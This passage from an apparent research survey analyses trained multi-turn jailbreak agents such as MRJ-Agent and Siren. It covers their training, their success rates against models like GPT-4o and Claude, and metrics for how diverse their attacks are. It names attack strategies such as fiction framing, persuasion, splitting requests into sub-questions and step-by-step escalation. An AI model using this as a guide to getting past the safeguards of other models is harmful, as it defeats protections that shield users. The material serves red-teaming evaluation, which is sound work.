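The symbol y_l is the question from the lower-scoring dialogue (the "loser"). f_w measures how much more probable the preferred question has become since the first stage, and f_l measures the same change for y_l. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so f_w and f_l are both 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred question and halves that of the other, then f_w − f_l is about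 1.39, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

The usual version of this loss multiplies f_w and f_l by a constant β, which controls how far the model moves from its starting point. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a related method, sets β to 0.1. The same doubling and halving would then reduce the loss only to 0.63, so the model has to change much more to lower the loss by the same amount. The formula in *MRJ-Agent* has no β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1.

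Wang and colleagues formed the ranked pairs in two ways. Some pairs contain dialogues that use different strategies for the same request, and these can teach the agent which strategy suits which request. Other pairs contain the same questions put to two target models, one of which gave a more harmful answer. What the agent can learn from these is less clear, since it would have written identical questions in both dialogues.

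The agent is trained offline on a synthetic corpus. The paper describes this as training on interactive feedback, but the team collected all the feedback before training began. The agent interacts with a target only after training, when it carries out an attack.

### MRJ-Agent's results

The 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92% of 50 AdvBench requests against Llama 2 7B and on 100% against GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, the paper reports 98% in one comparison and 100% in another, a difference of one request. The team also checked that the agent's questions still pursued the original intent, so harmful answers on other subjects did not count.

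However, the agent had trained on the same 50 requests, so these figures do not show how well it handles new ones. For a fairer test, the team used JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, after removing those that overlapped with AdvBench. With two trials of ten rounds each, the agent succeeded on 93.9% of the remaining 82 requests, which suggests that it had not merely memorised its training dialogues. Its success rate was lowest for sexual content, at 71.4%. The paper does not name the target model.

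The number of rounds matters a great deal, as the results against Llama 2 7B show.

| Agent | Trials | Up to 5 rounds | Up to 10 rounds | Up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1 | 32% | 92% | 94% |
| 7 billion parameters | 2 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 billion parameters | 1 | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 billion parameters | 2 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

The headline figure of 92% is therefore for conversations of up to ten rounds. Wang and colleagues compare it with 14% for each of two earlier multi-round attacks, but say they limited the dialogues in that comparison to three to five rounds, as the earlier studies had. At five rounds, their own agent reached 32%, still above 14% but by a much smaller margin.

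A second trial raises the success rate from 32% to 88%. Two independent attempts with a 32% chance each would succeed at least once only 54% of the time. A likely reason for the larger increase is that the paper's pseudocode never clears the agent's record of the conversation between trials. The agent can then pick up where it left off, so two trials of five rounds work much like one trial of ten.

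To measure what persuasion adds, the team sent the prepared sub-questions to the target models in a fixed order, without the trained agent. The original requests had all failed when asked directly, but when split into sub-questions they succeeded 16% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 25% against GPT-4. Rewriting the sub-questions with persuasion strategies raised these rates to 32.8% and 39.7%. Multi-faceted evidence helped most, while reflective thinking did slightly worse than no strategy.

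Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to 92% to the agent's ability to adapt its questions. That is plausible, but the agent also had more rounds than the average prepared dialogue had questions, and it had trained on the test requests. The paper also doesn't report the agent's performance before preference optimisation, so the contribution of that stage is unknown.

When the team extended the limit to 15 rounds, the smaller agent's questions became somewhat repetitive, while the larger agent's stayed relevant and fairly diverse. Both agents had the same strategies to learn from, so a short list of strategies cannot be the only cause of repetition.

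### Siren and turn-level feedback

*Siren* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) tested the two training stages separately. Its agent also learns from stored dialogues, but these follow one of two human-written plans. One plan introduces a topic, asks how people can protect themselves from it, and then asks how someone might do it. The other gets the target to imagine the harmful behaviour as part of a story. This resembles Crescendo, an earlier attack that escalates step by step.

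The researchers wrote a few examples of each plan, and a language model produced more. GPT-4o then answered the questions one by one, and a language model labelled each answer harmful or harmless, which Zhao and Zhang call turn-level feedback. When an answer was harmful, the researchers kept the question that led to it and all the questions before it, even those with harmless answers, so that the training set included the early questions that prepare a success. To avoid training on the test requests, they removed any training goal whose similarity to a test request exceeded 0.8, which left 255 goals.

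After fine-tuning on these dialogues, the agent was trained with DPO. The preferred questions came from the training set, and the rejected ones came from Baichuan-13B, a weaker model that often wrote in the wrong language, ignored the format or asked ineffective questions. The agent could learn from these pairs to avoid clumsy output, but it had less training than MRJ-Agent in telling a good strategy from a slightly better one. The paper also omits the function σ from the DPO loss, possibly by mistake. As printed, the loss could fall without limit, and the reference model would have no influence on training because its term is a constant.

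The table shows how an agent based on Mistral-7B performed on 50 AdvBench requests after different kinds of training on both plans.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64% | 24% | 12% | 2% |
| fine-tuning only | 68% | 58% | 68% | 10% |
| DPO only | 52% | 48% | 18% | 12% |
| both | 86% | 86% | 70% | 28% |

Against GPT-4o, imitation accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and DPO adds one successful request out of 50. DPO adds much more against the other three targets, but it does not always help. When the agent trained only on the first plan, adding DPO after fine-tuning lowered the success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 54%.

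The choice of plan mattered about as much as the training. In the main tests, the Mistral-based agent succeeded on 34% of requests against GPT-4o with the first plan and 66% with the story plan. Zhao and Zhang suggest that the final question in the first plan is often too direct. In one dialogue they describe, an agent trained on both plans combined them, although every training example used only one. An agent can evidently recombine the strategies in its examples, but one case doesn't show how often this happens or whether it helps.

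These success rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4 classified 70% of the attacks on GPT-4o as successes, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified only 4% as successes. Zhao and Zhang prefer the higher figure because a GPT judge agreed well with human annotators and Llama Guard missed many unsafe answers. However, their judge was given only the answer and checked it for any potentially harmful content, so it could count an answer as a success even if it didn't serve the original intent.

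Other teams have since retrained Siren for their own comparisons, with very different results. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 47.1% with three attempts per request, while He and colleagues report 64.8% with only one. The choice of targets explains part of the difference, but even on the same HarmBench benchmark and target, Qwen2.5-7B, Siren scored 46.2% in the first study and 74.6% in the second. A new method's lead over Siren may therefore depend on how well its developers rebuilt Siren.

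### What is learned and what is fixed

| Work | Fixed beforehand | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | two five-step scripts | nothing |
| Wang and colleagues | 13 strategies, instructions for splitting requests, stored dialogues | which question to ask next, and which strategy suits the request and the target's answers |
| Zhao and Zhang | two plans, stored dialogues | which question to ask next, and how to word it |
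| Guo, Li and colleagues | four categories of attack | which question to ask next, updated on new dialogues |

Wang and colleagues' agent is more flexible than a script because it receives no strategy name and can change course after any answer. But people wrote the list of strategies used in its training dialogues, as well as the instructions for splitting requests. The agent may use a strategy outside that list, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so.

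Guo, Li and colleagues relaxed a different restriction by letting their agent learn from its own new attacks as well as from stored examples. They sorted known multi-round attacks into four categories, including role play and splitting a request into parts, and fine-tuned the agent on examples of these. The agent then attacked the target in three successive stages, and after each stage they applied DPO to the new dialogues. A question counted as better if its dialogue ended with a higher reward, which combined the harmfulness of the answers with the diversity of the attacks. The average success rate against six targets rose from 58.1% after the first stage to 63.9% after the third. However, the agent's starting examples still came from the four categories.

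Xiong and colleagues argue that this kind of preference training is short-sighted. They say Siren and MTSA both reward each question for the harm in the immediate answer, and so undervalue innocent questions that prepare a later success. This doesn't fit either paper's own description well. For Siren, Zhao and Zhang kept early questions with harmless answers, and for MTSA, Guo, Li and colleagues ranked questions by how the dialogue ended. Xiong and colleagues trained their own agent by reinforcement learning on the outcome of whole conversations, and it did score higher than MTSA in their tests, at 86.2% against 67.3%.

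*SEMA* (2026) describes an attacker fine-tuned on its own unfiltered dialogues instead of a curated corpus, so that predefined strategies do not limit what it explores during later reinforcement learning.

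## How can one tell whether attacks are diverse?

Researchers need a way to measure an attacker's range before they can test whether predefined strategies narrow it. Several measures exist, and they can rank the same attackers in different orders. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that the field has not agreed on one. A set of attacks can vary in wording, intent or strategy, and most measures mix these together.

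Diversity is also easy to achieve if the attacks don't have to work. In the jailbreak tests by Beutel and colleagues, a model without any attack training wrote the most varied prompts, with a diversity score of 0.24, but only 1% of them succeeded. An attacker trained only to succeed did so 96% of the time, but its diversity score was 0.02. A diversity score therefore means little without a success rate, unless it counts only successful attacks.

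### Word overlap

The simplest measures compare words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in a set of reference texts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) explains that Self-BLEU uses the same attacker's other attacks as the references, so a low score means little repetition.

"Most of your friends have given up" and "Most of your colleagues have given up" share six of their seven words and four of their six two-word runs. Self-BLEU detects copied wording like this well, but a low score doesn't show that the strategies differ, as the two logical appeals against smoking illustrated.

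*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026), a study of models that accept images as well as text, defines text diversity as 1 minus the average Self-BLEU. Its attacker, which explored up to 15 strategies, scored 0.83, lower than the 0.88 for an earlier method that the paper describes as confined to a predefined strategy. The comparison is rough because the 0.88 was taken from the earlier method's own paper.

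Varied word choice can hide a lack of new strategies. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) compared three attackers trained identically, except that two had a mechanism to keep their word choice more random. One of these two used more settings for its requests, such as a documentary, a screenplay and a training course, but when the researchers read the attacks, they found that it still relied on a fairly narrow set of strategies.

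### Average embedding distance

Sentence embeddings cope better with paraphrase, because they reflect meaning more than wording. For n attacks, the average distance is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ [1 − cos(φ(yᵢ), φ(yⱼ))],

where φ(yᵢ) is the vector of attack i and the sum covers every pair. Identical attacks give 0. Some researchers halve each distance so that it cannot exceed 1.

A distance of 0.2 is hard to interpret on its own. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) therefore divides the average distance between a trained attacker's attacks by the same model's average before training, comparing only attacks with the same intent. A ratio of 0.75 means the attacker has lost a quarter of its original spread. In three training runs, the final ratios were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63.

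Part of that loss may come from the length of the attacks, which roughly doubled during training in two of the runs. Longer pairs tended to be closer together before training, with an average distance of 0.20 to 0.21 among the longest third of pairs and 0.24 to 0.26 among the shortest third. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the ratios rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

Intent distorts the measure much more. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write attacks that combined 50 AdvBench intents with nine of the 40 persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues list. They then used two embedding models to measure the cosine similarity between pairs of prompts.

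| What the two prompts share | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|
| intent and technique | 0.705 | 0.682 |
| intent only | 0.607 | 0.553 |
| technique only | 0.392 | 0.388 |

With the first embedding model, changing the technique lowers the similarity by 0.098, while changing the intent lowers it by 0.313, more than three times as much. The gap is smaller with the second embedding model, 0.129 against 0.294. Song and colleagues found the same pattern with five strategies from another list. Because a single model wrote all the prompts, its style may have made the techniques look more alike than if several authors had written them.

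An attacker can therefore look diverse just because its test set covers many subjects. If it makes ten attempts at each of ten intents, there are 4,950 pairs of attacks, and only 450 of them share an intent. The average distance then depends mostly on how much the intents differ, which the attacker didn't choose. Song and colleagues found this problem when they measured ADV-LLM, another trained attacker, on AdvBench. Its average distance was 0.305, not far below their own attacker's 0.372. After they removed the effect of intent, ADV-LLM's score fell to 0.004 and their attacker's to 0.363.

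Comparing only attacks with the same intent avoids this problem, but it cannot detect an attacker that repeats the same strategies for every intent. Suppose an attacker always approaches the library chatbot first as a reviewer on a deadline, then as a forgetful reader, and then as a translator. Its three attempts for any one novel look varied, even though it uses the same three approaches for every novel.

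### Removing the intent

Another solution is to remove the intent from the embeddings before comparing them. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first depending on the intent and the second on the strategy. Attack A is (0.9, 0.4). Attack B, with the same intent but another strategy, is (0.9, −0.4), and attack C, with another intent but A's strategy, is (−0.9, 0.4). The cosine similarity is 0.67 between A and B and −0.67 between A and C, so changing the strategy lowers the similarity much less than changing the intent. Without the first number, the similarity depends only on the strategy and becomes −1 between A and B and 1 between A and C.

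In a real embedding, no single number stands for the intent, so researchers have to estimate which directions carry it. Beutel and colleagues did this in 2024. They embedded the example attacks that represented the goals in a training batch and used a matrix decomposition to find perpendicular directions that span these vectors. With those directions as the columns of a matrix Q, they computed

φ_style(y) = φ(y) − φ(y)P, where P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ.

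The product φ(y)P is the part of the attack's vector that lies along the goal directions. Beutel and colleagues treat the rest as the attack's style.

They then trained one attacker to vary its attacks overall and another to vary only their style. The first scored 0.15 for overall diversity and 0.38 for style, and the second scored 0.14 and 0.48. Each scored higher on the measure its training rewarded, but the overall scores hardly differ and results varied considerably between training runs. An older method that rewards novelty produced attacks that looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though it scored about four times as high on both measures as the attacker trained only to succeed.

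Song and colleagues estimate the intent directions from the attacks. They label each attack with its intent and apply LEACE, a published method that transforms the vectors so that no linear classifier can recover the labels. They caution that more complex traces of the intent may remain.

The method can also remove evidence of strategy along with intent if attackers tend to use a particular strategy for a particular intent. LEACE can remove up to one direction fewer than the number of intents. For AdvBench's 520 intents, that limit exceeds the 384 dimensions of the embedding model Song and colleagues used to score diversity, so LEACE could remove much of the information about strategy. With their 159 HarmBench intents, it leaves more of the embedding intact.

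### Jailbreak-R1 and AutoDAN-Turbo

The choice of measure can reverse a published ranking. Guo and colleagues compared Jailbreak-R1, which they trained by reinforcement learning, with AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that builds its own strategy library. Their diversity score combines textual and semantic similarity to a loosely defined reference set. Jailbreak-R1 scored higher on all eight targets, for example 0.978 against 0.907 on GPT-3.5. However, its training had rewarded low Self-BLEU and low embedding similarity, which are much the same qualities that the diversity score measures.

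Song and colleagues later measured both attackers in four ways on each of two test sets. In the table, "same intent" means they compared only attacks with the same intent, and "pooled" means they compared attacks across all intents.

| Test set and comparison | Jailbreak-R1 | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, same intent | 0.254 | 0.269 |
| AdvBench, pooled | 0.406 | 0.372 |
| AdvBench, same intent, intent erased | 0.171 | 0.212 |
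| AdvBench, pooled, intent erased | 0.193 | 0.243 |
| HarmBench, same intent | 0.213 | 0.258 |
| HarmBench, pooled | 0.442 | 0.420 |
| HarmBench, same intent, intent erased | 0.288 | 0.277 |
| HarmBench, pooled, intent erased | 0.320 | 0.343 |

The 0.978 from the first study and the 0.193 from the second are on different scales. The studies also used different test sets and ran the attackers differently, so only the order of the two attackers can be compared between them. Within the second study, the pooled rows use the same attacks and the same embedding model, and erasing the intent by itself reverses the order on both test sets, so some of Jailbreak-R1's apparent diversity probably came from the subjects of its requests.

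AutoDAN-Turbo leads in five of the eight comparisons, but Jailbreak-R1 is slightly ahead in one of the comparisons with the intent erased. These results cast doubt on Jailbreak-R1's original lead, but they don't establish that AutoDAN-Turbo is more diverse. Song and colleagues recommend measuring diversity with the intent erased, but they also used a similar measure as part of the reward when training their own attacker.

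### Counting strategies

Embedding distance doesn't identify the strategies an attacker used. To find out, researchers can label each attack with a strategy and examine how the labels are distributed. If a share pᵢ of the attacks uses strategy i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and the effective strategy count is 2ᴴ. If an attacker uses four strategies equally, H is 2 and the effective count is 4. If it uses one strategy 85% of the time and three others 5% each, H is 0.85 and the effective count is only 1.8, although a plain count would still give four.

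*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the effective count of tactics for two attackers, one trained against a fixed target and the other against a target that kept learning. GPT-4o assigned each of about 250 attacks per attacker to one of 35 tactics. The first attacker used a single tactic 86.3% of the time, for an effective count of 1.9. The second attacker's most common tactic made up 29.8% of its attacks, and its effective count was 4.6. The second attacker was only 17.8% more diverse when measured by embedding distance.

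Tava's three runs show a larger disagreement between the two kinds of measure. By the end of training, the first and third attackers had lost almost the same share of their embedding distance, with ratios of 0.64 and 0.62. Tava also sorted successful attacks from training into seven families and reported their entropy, which can be converted to an effective number of families. For the first attacker, this number was about 2 in the last four updates, when one family made up around 80% of its successes. For the third, it stayed between about 3.5 and 4.4 throughout training. The distances and labels come from different sets of attacks, but the loss of distance alone would not show that, of these two attackers, only the first had come to rely mainly on one family.

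Some researchers divide the entropy by its maximum, log₂ K for a list of K strategies, to get a score between 0 and 1. This score depends on the length of the list. Four equally used strategies score 1 on a list of four but 0.38 on a list of 40, while the effective count is 4 in both cases. *ASPIRE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, reports this normalised entropy together with the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ², which is the chance that two randomly chosen attacks belong to different categories. The index is 0.75 for the even attacker above and 0.27 for the uneven one. It gives little weight to rare categories, so a few successes in them cannot make an attacker look diverse.

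A tester who wants to find every weakness may care about those rare hits, since one success is enough to expose one. A plain count of strategies includes them, but it grows with the number of attacks. On average, ten attacks by the even attacker would include 3.8 different strategies, and ten by the uneven one would include 2.2. After 100 attacks, both averages would round to 4.0. Comparing ten attacks from one attacker with 100 from another would therefore be unfair.

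Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. They use a method called rarefaction to estimate how many species each sample would contain if it were smaller. Song and colleagues apply this method to successful attacks. They shuffle each attacker's successes 80 times and calculate the average number of distinct strategies among the first x successes, which gives a curve that rises with x. They can then compare attackers at the same x.

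The curve doesn't show how many failed attempts each success required. It can also favour attackers that hold long conversations, because Song and colleagues allow several strategy labels per conversation. Successful conversations averaged 3.07 strategies for their own five-turn attacker and 1.41 for AutoDAN-Turbo, which sends single prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo therefore has fewer chances to add a new strategy for the same number of successes.

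### What strategy labels miss

All these counts depend on who or what assigns the labels. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the most dominant tactic in each attack, so an attack that combined two tactics counted towards only one. Song and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini choose several labels from the 20 closest matches in a list of 397, and it had to quote at least 15 characters from the attack as evidence for each. The quotation shows that the words appear in the attack, but the model may still have misread their purpose. Tava gave each attack the label whose description had the most similar embedding. These labels come from the same embedding model as the distances, so they aren't independent evidence, and Tava had no human labels to check them against.

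The result also depends on how finely the list divides strategies. In the list of 40 persuasion techniques, evidence-based persuasion and logical appeal are separate techniques in the same group. An attacker that uses only these two, equally often, has an effective count of 2 by technique but 1 by group. Song and colleagues merged their 397 labels into progressively shorter lists and recounted the strategies per conversation. They got these results for their own attacker and for TROJail, the attacker that Xiong and colleagues trained on whole conversations.

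| Labels in the list | Song and colleagues' attacker | TROJail |
|---|---|---|
| 397 | 3.07 | 2.91 |
| 120 | 2.51 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 2.07 | 2.21 |
| 7 | 1.87 | 1.90 |

The attacker that uses more strategies per conversation when they are counted with the longest list uses slightly fewer when they are counted with the shortest. The effective counts of Liu and colleagues, which are based on 35 tactics, therefore cannot be compared directly with counts based on Tava's seven families.

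A long list may also contain entries that aren't really strategies. One of the 397 entries covers requests for suppliers of illicit goods, which describes what the attacker wants, not how it asks. With labels like this, a wider range of intents can raise the strategy count, which can reintroduce the confounding that Song and colleagues removed from the embeddings. Another entry covers undisguised requests for help with wrongdoing, which many researchers would treat as the absence of a strategy.

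Fixed lists work least well for strategies that nobody has named yet. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their list cannot incorporate new strategies as they emerge. Tava's method had an "Other" label for attacks that resembled none of the seven descriptions, but none of the 5,616 successful attacks from the last three rounds of each run received it. The attackers may have invented nothing new, or the threshold for a match may have been so low that new strategies were matched to existing descriptions.

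In *TreeTeaming*, Li and colleagues measure diversity without a fixed list. They embed each strategy's name together with a prompt that uses it, then measure how far apart the strategies are and how evenly they spread. They argue that an unstructured library tends to fill up with superficial variants of one approach, which a plain count would treat as separate strategies. Their measure gives less weight to near-copies, but a familiar strategy with an unusual description could still look new.

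Liu and colleagues tested for novelty by measuring how improbable the attacks were under the original model, from which they had trained the attacker. The perplexity was 8.62 for the original model's own attacks and 24.74 for the trained attacker's. They call this strong evidence of novelty, but a model's own writing normally has low perplexity under that model, and odd wording raises perplexity even when the strategy is old.

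## Why would a fixed list and stored examples narrow what an attacker finds?

Since at least 2024, researchers have blamed predefined strategies for the narrow range of automated attacks. Most do so when introducing their own alternatives, and few test this explanation separately from their other changes.

### The history of the claim

In *AutoDAN-Turbo*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a list written by people can contain only the strategies its designers imagine, and that attackers usually apply one strategy at a time, which leaves combinations largely unexplored. In *AUTO-RT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that an attacker given a set of strategies tests only how the target responds to that set. They therefore trained an attacker to search for strategies as well as prompts. In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) expect fixed strategies to stop working as models improve.

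Other papers make the same argument about other fixed components. *AutoRed* (2025) applies it to seed prompts, the existing prompts that many programs rewrite. *AutoRISE* (2026) extends it to attackers whose strategy libraries grow, because researchers still write the procedure that turns a strategy into a prompt. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) suggests more cautiously that an earlier method "may lack diversity" because of its narrow prompt templates.

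Some of these diagnoses contradict each other. PAIR and TAP are two methods that revise a prompt after each answer. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute the methods' limited diversity to a lack of guidance about strategies, while Guo and colleagues attribute it to predefined strategies. Xu and colleagues rate the diversity of both as high, in the same table from which they conclude that attacks designed by people recycle fixed patterns. The table rates diversity by the number of prompt variants per goal, with fewer than 10 as low and more than 100 as high, so it doesn't distinguish new strategies from new wording. It rates Zeng and colleagues' persuasive paraphraser medium and MRJ-Agent high, although MRJ-Agent's 13 strategies come from Zeng and colleagues' list.

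Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. They claim that attackers that look for strategies by trial and error find only a narrow range of successful attacks, and that a very long list of known tactics is part of the remedy.

The usual evidence is a comparison between whole systems. Liu, Li and colleagues, for example, report an average success rate 74.3% higher than that of Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight predefined strategies. But the two systems also search for prompts differently, so the gap could have several causes.

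### The attacker as a mixture

A formula helps to separate the parts of the argument. Suppose an attacker first chooses a strategy s for the intent x and then writes a prompt y. The probability of any particular prompt is

p(y | x) = Σₛ π(s | x) · q(y | x, s),

where π(s | x) is the chance of choosing the strategy, q(y | x, s) is the chance of wording it that way, and the sum covers the strategies on the list. Statisticians call this a mixture. Liu, Zhou and colleagues build their attacker in two such parts, with one model that generates a strategy and another that rephrases the request accordingly. In Zeng and colleagues' broad scan, π was 1/40 for every technique and the trained paraphraser supplied q. MRJ-Agent receives no strategy name, so it has to learn both parts from its stored dialogues.

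An attacker targeting the library chatbot might pose as a reviewer in half of its attempts, a forgetful reader in 30% and a translator in 20%. If the chatbot gives away endings only when asked for a quiz about the plot, this attacker has no reason to try that request, however it words its questions.

### Strategies that are not on the list

The formula gives an unlisted strategy a probability of zero if every prompt uses only its assigned strategy. In practice, Zeng and colleagues' paraphraser sometimes failed to apply the named technique, and a prompt that does apply it may also use another. A model can also know strategies that nobody listed for it, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it used social proof. An unlisted strategy therefore has some probability of appearing, and how much the list narrows the attacks depends on that probability.

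Suppose that asking for a quiz works half the time and nothing else works. If an attacker's list omits the quiz, but 1 in 1,000 of its attempts happens to ask for one, the chance of at least one success in 400 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁴⁰⁰, or 18%. If the quiz were one of 41 equally likely strategies on the list, the chance would be over 99%. Without the quiz on its list, the attacker would need about 10,000 attempts to reach 99%. A missing strategy is therefore a more serious problem in a short test than in a very long one.

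A short list of strategies can miss many that work. Song and colleagues labelled the strategies used in successful attacks on GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each target, the ten most common of their 397 strategies made up only 47–55% of all uses. The order also differed between targets, even though the researchers had generated the attacks against Llama 3.1 8B and replayed them unchanged. Hiding the request in fiction was the most common strategy against GPT-5 mini, while asking for step-by-step instructions was the most common against the other two. Many of the 397 labels overlap, so the true spread may be smaller.

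Researchers who reuse a list of strategies also reproduce its gaps. *RedAgent* (2024) describes an attacker that uses all 40 of Zeng and colleagues' techniques. Its developers chose them because most other studies had described their strategies in too little detail. A developer who tests a model with RedAgent, MRJ-Agent and the persuasive paraphraser may therefore get less coverage than expected from using all three.

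### Imitating stored examples

An attacker that imitates its stored examples perfectly reproduces their mixture of strategies. If 60% of the examples use role play, so will about 60% of its prompts.

Any probability the attacker keeps for other kinds of prompt increases its training loss, but only slightly. Keeping 5% for prompts unlike the examples adds −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to the loss on each example, while a 100-token example has a loss of about 69 if the attacker gives each token a probability of 50%. Because the penalty for keeping other strategies is small, an attacker may retain much of its original range after brief training.

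Liu, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that imitation can narrow an attacker a good deal. They gave one attacker four example strategies in its prompt and fine-tuned another on strategies that had succeeded. For all 16 smaller targets, the fine-tuned attacker's strategies were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the prompted attacker. The result was reversed for two larger targets. For Llama 3 70B, the similarity was 0.64 after fine-tuning and 0.87 with examples in the prompt. Because the fine-tuning data contained only successes, the comparison can't separate the effect of imitation from that of selecting what worked.

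In Guo and colleagues' tests, stored examples were associated with greater diversity. They trained one version of their attacker with initial fine-tuning on 2,000 examples and another without it. The fine-tuned version scored higher for diversity against all eight targets, for example 0.978 compared with 0.869 on GPT-3.5. The examples came from WildTeaming, which had collected thousands of jailbreak tactics from the internet, and they probably introduced the attacker to approaches it would rarely have tried. Both versions then received rewards for diversity, and the score has the weaknesses described earlier, but the result fits the mixture argument. Imitation makes an attacker's range more like that of its examples, which can be wider than the range it would have without them.

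In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker on examples from nine categories of harm and tested it on five others. Training raised its success rate in the new categories too, but the improvement shrank when they used more than 3,000 examples per category. They conclude that the attacker had overfitted to the strategies that worked in the nine training categories.

### Keeping only the successes

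Developers often train attackers only on prompts that worked. If strategy i has a share pᵢ of the attempts and a success rate rᵢ, its share of the successes is

pᵢ′ = pᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ.

An attacker that perfectly imitates the successes it was trained on will then use strategy i with probability pᵢ′. The table shows an attacker that starts by using three strategies equally often and trains on its own successes after each round. The strategies succeed 40%, 20% and 10% of the time.

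| Rounds of training | 40% strategy | 20% strategy | 10% strategy | Effective count | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.00 | 23% |
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 2.60 | 30% |
| 2 | 76% | 19% | 5% | 1.95 | 35% |
| 3 | 88% | 11% | 1% | 1.52 | 37% |

The attacker's success rate rises every round, but the weakest strategy may be the only one that works for certain requests. The chance that ten attempts include that strategy at least once falls from 98% at the start to 39% after two rounds.

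Real attackers show the same pattern. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) re-examined three earlier runs of reinforcement learning, which also makes successful attacks more probable. At each of the 72 updates, the successful attacks were more similar to each other than the full set of attacks on the same requests. The table shows how the share of one family of strategies, hypothetical framing, changed.

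| Run | Share of attacks, first three updates | Share of successes, first three updates | Share of attacks, last three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 18.4% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 14.5% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 10.5% | 41.1% |

By the formula above, a strategy's share of successes divided by its share of attacks gives its success rate relative to the average attack. Early in the first, second and third runs, this ratio was about 2.7, 2.1 and 1.3 for hypothetical framing. The higher the early ratio, the more hypothetical framing dominated at the end of the run, though three runs are too few to establish a rule.

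Tava gave the attacker no list of strategies and no examples to imitate, so an attacker's range can narrow without either. *SEMA* reports that a single trained attacker also tends to settle into a narrow style, while attackers from separate training runs learn noticeably different strategies. So a tester could regain some range by training several attackers.

Selection also acts on wording. In one of Tava's runs, the mix of families (π) became more even, but attacks within families (q) became more alike, which a longer list would not have prevented. The average distance between attacks of the same family on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

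Developers can counter the concentration when they choose the training data. Zeng and colleagues balanced their successful prompts across techniques. Hu and colleagues tested repeatedly deleting one of the two most similar examples in a pool of successful prompts. They varied the size of the starting pool but always trained the same attacker on 2,000 examples per category of harm. They then estimated the number of distinct topics in up to 1,000 successful attacks per category.

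| Training examples per category | Average success rate | Distinct topics |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21.1% | 196.1 |
| 2,000 chosen at random | 56.2% | 181.9 |
| 2,000 left from 3,000 | 54.9% | 216.1 |
| 2,000 left from 5,000 | 52.5% | 346.4 |

Removing near-duplicates from the largest pool nearly doubled the number of topics compared with random selection, and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. However, the measure counts topics, and an attacker can cover many topics with one strategy. The figure for the untrained attacker is also probably too low, because it had fewer than 1,000 successes in some categories.

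### When the target changes

Stored examples record what worked on the target when they were collected. If developers later retrain the target, an attacker trained on those examples keeps using strategies that may no longer work.

An attacker that relies mostly on one strategy loses more when developers block it. Suppose they completely block the 40% strategy from the earlier example. The attacker with two rounds of training used that strategy in 76% of its attempts, so its success rate falls from 35% to about 4%. An attacker that had kept using all three strategies equally would still succeed 10% of the time.

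Diao and colleagues measured the effect over three rounds in which they trained an attacker and a target against each other. They had first fine-tuned the attacker on a stored set of 16,000 prompts. That original attacker succeeded with 54.9% of its prompts against the original target, but with 16.4%, 6.3% and 3.1% against the target after its first, second and third updates. The attacker they had kept updating succeeded with 74.0% against the final target. This is a severe test because the target's first update was trained on the original attacker's own prompts, and an ordinary update might reduce its success less.

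The updated attacker recovered without a new list. In every round, Diao and colleagues gave it sample prompts from the same stored set, which covers nine styles of attack, but they trained it on new attempts against the current target. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence against offline training than against predefined strategies.

### Combining and extending strategies

An attacker that can combine strategies has more options than the number of strategies on its list. For example, 40 techniques make 780 pairs. Zymet and colleagues use 13,311 tactics, also from WildTeaming, and 50,500 harmful queries, which allow more than 8 trillion instructions that combine one query with two tactics. A small neural network learns which combinations are promising and picks one from each set of 500 random candidates. In 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B, the combinations it picked in its most success-oriented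 setting succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 8.8% for random combinations.

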